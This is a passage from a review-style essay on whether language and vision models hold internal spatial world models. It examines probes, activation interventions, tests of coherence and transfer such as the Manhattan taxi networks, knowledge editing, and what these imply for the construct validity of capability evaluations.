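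A simpler explanation for the difference is that steps towards the truth get smaller as the error shrinks, while steps away from it get larger. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away multiplies the error by the same factor. If that factor is 1.1, an error of 1 degree grows to about 2,000 degrees after 80 steps. No text would produce such an activation, and it would probably ruin the answer to any question. The test also had no comparison with random changes.

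Country labels alone would produce the result for Tokyo, even though it looks more specific. Suppose activations contained only one number per country, set to 1 for the city's country and 0 for the others. The best linear probe for longitude would weight each number by that country's average longitude, which is about 138 for Japan, 105 for China, −52 for Brazil and −64 for Argentina. Moving west along these weights with α = −0.001 would lower Japan's number by 0.138 and China's by 0.105, and raise Brazil's by 0.052 and Argentina's by 0.064. A model with these activations would move away from East Asia and towards South America, as GPT-Neo did, even though it has no map.

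Both tests prompted the model only for the country, so they cannot distinguish a change of position from a change of country label. This is a serious problem because almost all of the probe's score in Barenholtz's Llama-2 results depended on information correlated with country.

### Interventions on spatial relations

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) avoided geography by giving the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 descriptions of simple scenes, such as "The cup is above the table". They found a direction for each of six relations, added it to the activation at the last token before the answer, and asked the model where the object was. In 100 trials for each relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for *above*, *below* and *left*, 79 times for *right*, 62 times for *in front* and 5 times for *behind*.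 The overall success rate was 74.3%.

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that *in front of* is harder because it takes several tokens. This doesn't explain the result for *behind*, which is a single word and had by far the lowest score.

A bigger problem is that the change was made at the last token, where the model is about to produce the answer, so a direction taken from sentences containing "above" may simply make the word "above" more likely. A better test would be to change the activation at "cup" and ask the model whether rain would hit the cup or the table first. The main results also include no comparison with a random direction.

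*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* compares three tasks: combining statements about where objects are, tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and calculating a position after a series of moves. In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49%, 28% and 62% on them. Linear probes recovered positions in the first and third tasks with an R² of about 0.4 at best, and could not recover the facing direction at all.

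In the task with moves, the researchers replaced activations with ones recorded from a different series of moves (activation patching). This shifted the answers towards the other position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the features most closely tied to position lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

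The model therefore appears to use some spatial information, but only 12% to 18% of the features were shared between tasks. The researchers contrast this with animals' cognitive maps, which support many tasks at once. They also call the representations transient, because probes did much worse in the final layers. This drop is weaker evidence of a defect, since the position is no longer useful once the model has computed the answer.

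One result is hard to reconcile with the others. Removing spatial features lowered accuracy on facing direction by 29%, although probes had found no information about facing direction and the model already scored close to chance. If 29% is a relative drop, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. Because the model could not track facing direction to begin with, the drop must have another cause. Perhaps the removed features helped it favour common answers, since its errors were biased towards directions such as north and east.

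### Pairwise links or one shared map

Qin and colleagues ran the most detailed interventions, and they used the model itself as the decoder. They tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt made two statements about three names, and the 14 kinds of task included judging which place is farther east or north.

After a model reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", it can use these sentences to answer a question only through their activations, so the activations must contain whatever it has retained about the family. Qin and colleagues recorded the activations for two texts, pasted parts of one set into the other, and asked the model questions about the combination, which they call a mosaic.

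The first experiment replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the corresponding "Eve" in the other text, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". If the model attaches a fact such as "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, it should still give Daisy as Eve's mother. If it stores the structure of the family separately from the names, it should put Eve in Beth's place and give Alice as her mother.

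The models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. They also answered that Carol was Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still named Beth. Eve had apparently taken Beth's role in the whole family, not just in the sentence the researchers changed.

This suggests that an activation may be roughly a sum of two parts, one for the name and one for the role:

a(name, role) ≈ φ(name) + ψ(role)

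If so, subtracting two activations for the same name in different roles should cancel the name:

a(Daisy, granddaughter) − a(Daisy, grandmother) ≈ ψ(granddaughter) − ψ(grandmother)

Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. In most of the tasks and models tested, the models then answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places. This is much better evidence of use than the Tokyo experiment, because a direction found with one name worked on other names and the answers changed to fit a particular new arrangement.

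The next experiment tested when a model infers from two mother-daughter links that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. It might do so on reading Carol's name, by giving each person a position in one family tree, or it might store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used the text "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They took the activations from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" and pasted them into the original text. If those activations contain Carol's position in the whole family, she should become Alice's sister. If they contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both texts, she should remain Alice's granddaughter.

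The answers generally matched the second prediction, so the models relied mainly on pairwise links rather than a global coordinate system. This resembles the hierarchical storage that Stevens and Coupe proposed for people.

The exceptions were mostly in the family tasks. When the researchers pasted activations from the granddaughter text into the sister text instead, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions about Alice and Carol according to the granddaughter text and another according to the sister text. The models may therefore hold some information about overall position as well, and Qin and colleagues could not explain what determines which kind of information a model uses for a given question.

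The experiment is also harder to interpret for the tasks closest to geography. If A is east of B and B is east of C, then A is east of C. Reversing the first statement leaves the relation between A and C unknown, but the models did not reliably answer "Unknown" in such cases. So it is unclear what a model with coordinates should have answered.

These results concern relations that a model has just read in a prompt, with only two links among three names. Coordinates would be barely more efficient than storing the links in so small a case, but they might be much more efficient for a thousand cities that a model learned about from millions of documents. The experiment therefore does not show how models store real geography. The lack of coordinates also does not rule out a usable world model, since a railway diagram can show how to get from one station to any other even if its distances and angles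 are wrong.

Another of these experiments shows that a structure a model uses can still produce contradictory answers. A transformer retrieves earlier information through pairs of keys, which determine where it looks, and values, which contain what it finds there. In Gemma 3 27B, the information about names held in about 1% of the keys and values was enough to answer the questions. Editing some of these keys and values made the model answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. No family tree fits both answers, so the model did not have the single record per entity that Marcus requires.

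The model also had spare copies of this information. At some stages, it could answer correctly using either the keys and values that the researchers kept or the ones they had removed. A model may therefore normally use a component even if removing it changes nothing.

### When decoding and answers disagree

Models that take images as well as text provide clear cases of information that a probe can read but the model uses badly. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. They then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. Guessing would be right half the time.

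| Relation | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy with the image | Model's accuracy with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

For left and right, the probe could decode the answer and the model used the image to give it. For front and behind, the model did worse with the image than without it, so it must have been using some visual information about depth but reversing it. Steering along the depth direction also moved the answers the wrong way. The same model was right about depth on two other benchmarks, so the reversal depends on the kind of question.

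An intervention can improve a model's answers without helping it use what is in the picture. Strengthening the vertical signal in layers 20 to 24 raised the model's accuracy on above and below from 59% to 79%. But the gain was 19 points with a grey image, compared with 21 with the real one, so nearly all of it had nothing to do with what was in the picture. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the model knew the answers and needed help to express them, even though the intervention left answers about left and right almost unchanged and did nothing in early layers.

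Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to a default towards answering "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always answered "above" would score 50% when both answers count equally, and this model scored 70% on that measure when shown a grey image. It probably also used the names of the objects, since lamps are usually above tables. If so, the intervention strengthened an association in language, even though it appeared to improve perception.

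Failed interventions can also mislead. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, moving activations along the probe's direction did not improve answers about depth, but a trained edit restricted to one direction improved them by 58 points. Changing a property may therefore require a different direction from the one that reads it best. Liao and colleagues also cite work by Basu and colleagues in which probes were almost perfect but interventions corrected only about 20% of a model's errors.

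A probe's result can also depend on where in the model researchers apply it. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) trained a probe on captions processed by CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. They then changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and tested whether the probe detected the new relation. The probe scored 0.930 above chance at the relation's own words, out of a possible 0.938. It scored only 0.070 on the vector CLIP uses for the whole caption, compared with 0.372 for simple word counts. The first score may show only that the probe can recognise a word. The second would give little reason to expect any success on benchmarks that test how words combine, yet such models score well above chance on them.

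*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which a model answers well but decoding fails. Sion gave Gemma 4 31B written descriptions of branching paths and asked which of two first steps led to the better reward. The model was right on all 60 problems with paths two steps long and on 48 of 60 with paths four steps long. Sion then trained a probe to identify the second stop on the path the model had not chosen. Problems were scored in related pairs, and the probe had to pick the right stop from six candidates in both problems of a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing and 19.5% for a method that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice.

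Sion found that the probe also failed to identify labels printed in the prompt, so the probe was inadequate, and its failure to find the other path doesn't show that the model never represented it. A better probe seemed to find the unchosen stop, but simple elimination did even better. There were only two stops at that depth, so identifying the chosen one was enough to infer the other.

Sion then designed pairs of problems in which elimination would not work. The improved probe passed its checks on the chosen path but was right about the unchosen one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the rules in a different order, it was right 70% of the time. Sion does not conclude that the information was absent. Even if it was, the model could have chosen well by another method, such as working backwards from the rewards.

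### Moving a city within its country

A specific test of geography would have to move a city without changing its country. Lyon is at 45.8 degrees north and 4.8 east. Moving it 278 kilometres west would put it almost exactly at Limoges. If the model answers from positions on a map, this one change should alter several answers by predictable amounts:

| Question about Lyon | True position | 278 km farther west |
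|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | France |
| Is it east or west of Paris? | East | West |
| How far is it from Bordeaux? | 437 km | 177 km |
| How far is it from Geneva? | 112 km | 382 km |
| Is it closer to Saint-Étienne or Limoges? | Saint-Étienne | Limoges |

To find the direction, researchers could subtract each country's average activation, as Barenholtz effectively did, and compare eastern with western towns in what remains. They could find the direction using German and Spanish towns, then apply it to French ones. If it still worked, its success would be much harder to explain by vocabulary specific to French regions, just as Daisy's role vector was more convincing because it worked on Alice and Carol. The change should be no larger than the differences between real French towns, so that the activation stays within its normal range.

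The shift might only have changed the region the model assigns to Lyon. Smaller shifts would help to detect this. If the model uses Lyon's position, shifting it half as far should put it about 302 kilometres from Bordeaux, while a change of region would more likely make the answer jump at some point as the shift grows.

The researchers would also need to check that the effect depends on where the city started, as Liao and colleagues did by removing the image. The same shift should move Marseille to within about 35 kilometres of Carcassonne, not near Limoges. An edit that only made places in western France more likely as answers would fail this check. An edit that made the word "west" more likely would also fail, because the distances would not change correctly.

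None of the experiments on cities described here included such a test. Success with many lesser-known towns would be strong evidence that the model uses positions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe's direction might be wrong, or the model might store Lyon's relations to other cities as separate links. In that case, changing one activation would alter the model's estimate of Lyon's distance from Bordeaux but not of its compass direction from Paris.

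## Do the answers fit one world, and do they carry over to new tasks?

Two kinds of test work without probes or interventions. The first checks whether a model's answers could all be true of a single world, and the second whether what the model learned in one task helps it with another.

### Two routes to the same place

A robot starts in room 1 of a corridor of five rooms, numbered from left to right, and each move takes it one room left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RRL both take it to room 2, so the same moves are possible after either one. The sequence RR takes it to room 3. The robot can move either way from room 2 or room 3, so the possible single moves don't distinguish them. But of these two rooms, only room 3 allows LL, and only room 2 allows RRR.

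*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two measures that apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

The first measure, compression, uses two sequences that end in the same state. The pair passes only if the model allows the same continuations after both, so a model that allows LL after RRL but not after R fails. The second measure, distinction, uses sequences that end in different states and has two parts:

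precision = real differences the model makes ÷ all differences the model makes

recall = real differences the model makes ÷ all real differences

Suppose a model allows LL only from room 3 but allows RRR from both rooms. On these two sequences alone, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal misses such mistakes, though it is much easier. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

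### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a short text with a start, a destination and a list of moves such as N or SE. The street map has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

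| Training routes | Legal next moves | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

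The first network found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones. Someone with a street map could find another way after a wrong turn, but the first network usually could not. Replacing only 1% of its moves cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A probe could read its position 91% of the time, so a network can have a high probe score and still navigate poorly after a few changed moves.

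The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The result included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes therefore had a pattern, as people's mistakes about Reno do. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

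### A false map or a lost driver

Even a driver with a perfect map will attempt impossible turns if she is wrong about where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found that its impossible turns came mostly from errors in tracking its location rather than errors in its map.

For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could read the network's current position correctly at least 90% of the time. They then changed that position by subtracting the current intersection's vector from the activation and adding the vector for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network made the right move from the new position, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections. The network had also learned how the streets connect. When the researchers inserted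 one intersection's vector and gave the network a move, the vector of the correct next intersection usually grew the most.

So the network has a map and uses it. Beckmann and colleagues showed that it uses its current intersection to choose legal moves and the compass direction of the destination to choose between them. A linear probe could also read the latitude and longitude of intersections from their vectors, with an R² of 0.988, but the researchers did not show that the network uses these coordinates.

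The errors arise because thousands of intersection vectors share a small part of the activation and overlap. Late in a ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and another intersection's vector can become stronger than it. The network may then make a move that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Rides that were still far from the destination this late were very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

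They also found a problem with the compression measure. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score was therefore a poor measure of whether the network had recognised that both routes led to the same place, because it depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride was.

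The networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes do seem to have poor maps. In the shortest-route network, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard for reading the position. The 91% in the table is higher because it averages over all positions in the test rides, so busy intersections count for more. All three networks produced impossible routes, and only examining their activations showed that the causes differed.

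More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Its compression was 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. A network also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and 95%. The test trips differed from those of 2024, so the scores are not directly comparable, but stopping training early probably caused some of the original incoherence.

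Vafa and colleagues also applied their measures to chatbots, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues left only one possible seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually allowed different further clues after each, giving it a compression score of only 0.21. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Writing out intermediate steps may remove much of the problem. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a transformer that did this activated almost the same neurons whenever two sequences led to the same state.

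### What a model assumes about a new task

A model could be coherent in the task it was trained on and still fail to apply what it learned to other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training models further on small new tasks and observing what they predicted for cases the new data didn't cover.

In the corridor, for example, the researchers could label each room 0 or 1 at random and train a model on sequences, each marked with the label of its final room. Even if the training examples don't include room 2, a model that learns in terms of rooms should give R and RRL the same label. Vafa and colleagues used 100 such tasks, each with 100 examples. They scored how consistently a model gave the same answer for the same state and different answers for different states, where 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect.

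In a corridor of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for keeping different states apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses the past into one running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks were more likely to confuse states that allow the same moves, such as positions 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor, or Othello boards with the same legal moves. Grouping states this way is enough to predict legal moves, but a network that does so may still have a finer map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also gave similar vectors to intersections with the same legal moves, although it could distinguish almost all of them.

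The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planets. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A computer search for the formula that best described the model's predictions gave a different answer for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance does not appear at all. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

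One objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so its positions do not reveal its mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other, and that model did no better. So the model almost certainly did not rely on Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it had five laws of its own, because a search for a formula that fits inaccurate predictions could easily return a different one each time.

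The models did carry something useful over to a new task. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more discs on the board, compared with 75% for one trained on that task alone. The test of whether a model treats identical boards alike did not detect this benefit, since the two models scored almost the same (0.70 and 0.71).

A smaller experiment gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, and asked them to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to use it here.

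### Exploring and following the shortest path

The taxi network trained on random walks had by far the best map. It also had the most data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the network trained on shortest routes. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the network trained on nearly shortest routes had 31 million and did no better than the one with 2.9 million.

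Baumgartner and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same kind of network and a million small mazes for each type of training. Each maze was a grid of 16 places with random two-letter names, so a network had to work out the layout from the walk it had just read.

In the network trained on random walks, a linear probe could read the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.93 by the eighth of 12 layers. Erasing the activations at all the earlier direction words ruined the network's ability to complete longer loops when done in the early layers, but made no difference from the eighth layer on. By that layer, the network had apparently turned the list of moves into a position.

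The network trained to find shortest paths had no such turning point and needed the direction words in every layer. It solved every problem of the kind it had practised, which began with a walk through all 16 places, but none where the walk had a different length. On routes straight across a larger grid of 25 places, it was right 3.6% of the time. Further training on random walks raised its average accuracy on the larger grid to 42%, but the network still needed the direction words in every layer.

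The random-walk network scored 98.3% on the larger grid, but it only had to choose a legal next step, while the other network had to give a complete shortest path. The erasure experiment is therefore better evidence that the networks differ than the accuracy scores are. It also fits the taxi results, since a network trained only on the best routes never has to learn where a wrong turn leads.

### A map learned from sentences

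*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* uses training data closer to ordinary language. The researchers placed 1,024 invented locations on a square 100 kilometres wide and trained a small Qwen model on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of them. The model's average error on the distances between the remaining pairs was 2.6% after training on 40% of the pairs and 0.1% after training on 80%. Memorising the training pairs would not be enough to do this. The model still had fairly plentiful data, since even at 40% each location appeared in about 400 training pairs.

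The model could also use what it had learned to answer a different kind of question. After further training, it judged whether a location lay inside a given circle or triangle, and it was right about 97% of the time for circles and 98% for triangles, even for locations not used in that training. This is direct evidence of transfer, whereas the test with held-out continents only showed that a probe's rule for reading coordinates did not carry over to new parts of the world.

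The model had learned where everything was, but this did not give it a dependable map of the roads. The researchers next trained it on shortest routes, and it gave the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs. But when they forced it onto a different road partway through, only 12% of its next choices were roads it could actually take. It recovered better near places where the training routes often turned.

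One version of the model learned only from questions and answers about distances and bearings. It was even more accurate on new pairs, with a distance error of 0.003%, but a nonlinear probe recovered only about half of the variance in the locations' coordinates. The researchers suggest this happened because training did not require the model to predict the locations' names. The model may have combined the information only after reading both names, whereas the probe was applied to one name at a time. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't answer new questions consistently.

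### Correcting one fact

The seeding experiments showed which of the Canadian students' beliefs about latitude depended on one another. Researchers can do something similar to a language model with knowledge editing, which changes its weights so that it gives a new answer to one question.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, point out that changing one fact should change others that depend on it. If an edit moves Rome to France, the Colosseum should move there too. They tested whether edited models drew such conclusions, combined the new fact with other facts, recognised the same person or place under another name, and left unrelated facts alone. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

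The editing methods scored between 38% and 66% on average. They did well when a question only used a different name for the same subject, but one method produced the right logical consequences just 5.5% of the time for well-known people and places. Leaving the weights unchanged and starting the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact usually worked better. With GPT-3, this reached 90% on one set of facts. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences, so the failures may reflect the editing methods more than how the models organise their knowledge. These models are now old, but researchers were still studying how edits spread in 2026, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

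An edit can also spread for reasons other than a world model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. An edit to one town might shift the answers for neighbouring towns even if the model has no map, because shared regional vocabulary gives them similar activations. A test therefore has to specify in advance exactly which answers should change.

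Suppose a model wrongly puts Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, and researchers train it to answer that Toronto is south of Portland. These questions would show how far the correction reaches:

| Question after the correction | One position per city | Separate facts about pairs | "South" has become a habit for Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Toronto north or south of Portland? | South | South | South |
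| Is it north or south of Seattle? | South | Unchanged | South |
| Is it north or south of Boston? | North | Unchanged | South |

Seattle is north of Portland, so if Toronto is south of Portland, it must also be south of Seattle. Boston is south of Toronto, so the model's answer to that comparison should stay the same. The researchers would have to choose comparisons that the model got wrong before the correction, or there would be nothing to change. They would also need to check whether Portland had moved north, because that alone could satisfy the correction. If Ottawa and Montreal moved south with Toronto, the model would be adjusting Canada as a region, much as the students adjusted Africa.

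Changing a fact in the prompt avoids the problems of editing. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues described a building in which one series of rooms led to $10 and another to $50. They then told the model that two doors had swapped destinations and asked which room to enter first. GPT-4 and earlier models could often solve simple layouts, but on others they invented connections or gave routes that looped. However, such prompts test whether a model can revise a map it has just read about, not whether it has a map of real cities.

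### How much coherence is enough?

Human mental maps would fail a strict test of coherence too, so failing one cannot by itself rule out a usable world model. The compression measure is also so strict that a model can score low while handling most continuations correctly. Beckmann and colleagues describe a version that samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair if there is even one false difference. A model that handled each continuation correctly 97.7% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half of the pairs (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5), which is roughly the score of the random-walk taxi network.

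Vafa and colleagues use the detour test to measure how much incoherence harms a network that already finds good routes. The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 mattered little when a tenth of its moves were detours and considerably more when three quarters were. But a low compression score does not reliably predict worse performance on detours. In the experiments of Teoh and colleagues, one training method gave a compression score of only 0.32, half that of ordinary training, yet its routes survived detours slightly more often (87% compared with 85%).

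Strict coherence matters more when people want to learn about the world from the model, for example by extracting a street map or a physical law. A few impossible streets make such a map misleading even if the model's routes rarely use them. For taxi rides, the choice of network depends on whether drivers can always follow the suggested route. If they can, the network trained on shortest paths would serve them better, because the one trained on random walks gives routes that wander as its training routes did. But the random-walk network has the better map, and a few closed streets would make the shortest-path network useless.

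## What this means for evaluating capabilities

People who evaluate AI systems usually want to predict how a system will behave on cases they didn't test. Suppose a delivery company needs a language model to judge which of two American towns is farther east, and it tests two models on pairs of towns in different states. The first model represents each town's location slightly imprecisely and is right 92% of the time, whichever states the towns are in. The second represents only which state each town is in and where the states are, so it is right only when the states' positions suggest the correct answer. If they suggest the wrong answer for 5% of the test pairs, the second model scores higher, at 95%. But if the company delivers mostly along the border between California and Nevada, where the states' positions might be misleading for 40% of pairs, the second model's accuracy falls to 60%.

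More testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026). Models mostly can't fill this gap by describing their own behaviour. In the same paper, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24).

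### Overstating and understating ability

An evaluator who finds a readable map inside a model may credit the model with abilities it lacks. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ten networks that process images or video. One probe was trained to locate an object that had left the camera's view. It did better with VideoMAE, a video network, than with eight of the other nine, but this may not mean that VideoMAE stores where things were in earlier frames. When the researchers removed those frames, the probe's error rose by only 2 degrees, a difference that could easily be chance, so the current frame apparently contained most of what the probe needed.

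Yin and colleagues also trained small predictors on the networks' activations to choose a camera movement towards a goal. Replacing the goal with one from another scene changed the direction of the predicted movement by 30 to 46 degrees, so the goal affected the output. But supplying the correct goal did not reliably bring the camera closer to it. The small predictors may be at fault, but an evaluator who stopped at the first result would have reported an ability to move towards a goal that the experiment had not shown.

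The opposite mistake is to conclude from wrong answers that a model lacks the knowledge. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 31% of the time about whether one object was in front of or behind another, although a probe could read the answer with 77% accuracy. The model had information about depth but was using it the wrong way round. Its accuracy was still only 33% when it was asked instead whether the object was closer to or farther from the camera.

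A better prompt can sometimes bring out what a model can do. The researchers behind *GPSBench* had earlier hidden part of a recorded journey and asked models to restore it. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, scored the restored routes from 0 to 100 by how much of them lay within 10 metres of the true ones. GPT-4.1's score depended heavily on how they presented the roads:

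| What GPT-4.1 received | Score |
|---|---|
| No road data | 39.9 |
| All the road data | 42.3 |
| All the road data, with instructions to plan the route first | 45.2 |
| A list of which roads connect, with instructions to plan first | 53.1 |
| Connections and road directions but no road shapes, with instructions to plan first | 58.7 |

Adding the road data raised the score by only 2.4 points. Reorganising the data and splitting the task into two steps added another 16.4 points, even though the last prompt was less than half as long as the second. An evaluator who tried only the second prompt would have badly underestimated how well GPT-4.1 reads a road network.

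Fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge a model already has, but it can teach new knowledge too. To tell these apart, researchers could fine-tune a model on towns along the border between the United States and Canada, then test it on towns along the border between France and Spain. Since the training examples contain nothing about French or Spanish towns, a model that improves on them must already have had useful information about their positions, and the training only taught it to use that information.

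### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covered no benchmarks published after 2024.

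At least 27% of the benchmarks used whatever test items were easily available. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics exam whose writers keep the arithmetic easy because students can't use calculators. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers. Tests that use city pairs have the same problem, because a list of famous cities contains few pairs that lie near a border and have relative positions that contradict what the border suggests.

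The choice of score matters as much as the choice of items. Truong and colleagues also scored the restored journeys by their average distance from the true path. Drawing a straight line across the gap did best by that measure, with an error of 4.7% of the route's length, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and 11.8% for Google Maps. By the first measure, Google Maps scored 65.0, GPT-4.1 63.3 and the straight line 45.4. Drawing a straight line isn't good navigation, so average distance is a poor measure of it. Even the first measure doesn't test only navigation, since Google Maps lost points because real travellers, especially hikers, often don't take the recommended route.

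Social scientists look for two signs that several tests measure the same ability, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to language models. Scores on the tests should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If questions about distances and directions test whether a model has an internal map, its scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with its scores on currencies or official languages. If all these scores correlate equally, the distance and direction questions may only measure how much the model knows about each country.

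Averages can hide failures even in a well-designed test. Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where objects were relative to one another, with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored 45.4% overall, but 74.9% on left-right questions, 26.9% on above-below questions and 16.3% on front-behind questions. It was good at the first kind, hardly better than guessing at the second and systematically wrong on the third. A robot that relied on the model would often reach in the wrong direction for objects at different depths.

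Averages also hide differences between regions. On the restored journeys, some models' scores were up to 50% lower in Africa than in North America. Truong and colleagues attribute this to training text that contains more about rich countries. Differences in the kinds of journey may also have contributed, because models did worse on hikes than on drives in every region.

Published test items also become less useful over time. Reno and San Diego have appeared in psychology papers since 1978, so a correct answer about them is now weak evidence that a model can answer correctly about any other pair. Bean and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark can become less informative even if no model trains on its questions, because developers keep the methods that raise the score. They recommend keeping some items secret and generating others by computer, which is easy for geography because there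 are so many towns. Truong and colleagues used journeys recorded in 2024 or later and found no significant difference between those from before and after each model's training cutoff.

### Reasoning steps and map tools

When a model can reason before it answers, or look places up, a correct answer is evidence of something different. Suppose a model correctly answers that Toronto is south of Portland, Oregon:

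| What the model could use | What the correct answer is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it had to answer at once | Its stored knowledge leads directly to the right answer |
| Time to reason | It can recall enough about both cities and combine it |
| Time, a map service and a calculator | The whole system can find two latitudes and compare them |

The delivery company should test the whole system, because that is what it will use. A system with tools will make different mistakes from a model on its own, such as looking up the wrong Portland. Only the first two conditions test the model on its own.

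The boundary between model and system isn't always obvious. GPT-4.1 had no navigation tool when it restored journeys, but the researchers' software had already calculated which way each road ran. The score of 58.7 therefore measures the model and that software together.

### The same problem with emotion and pain

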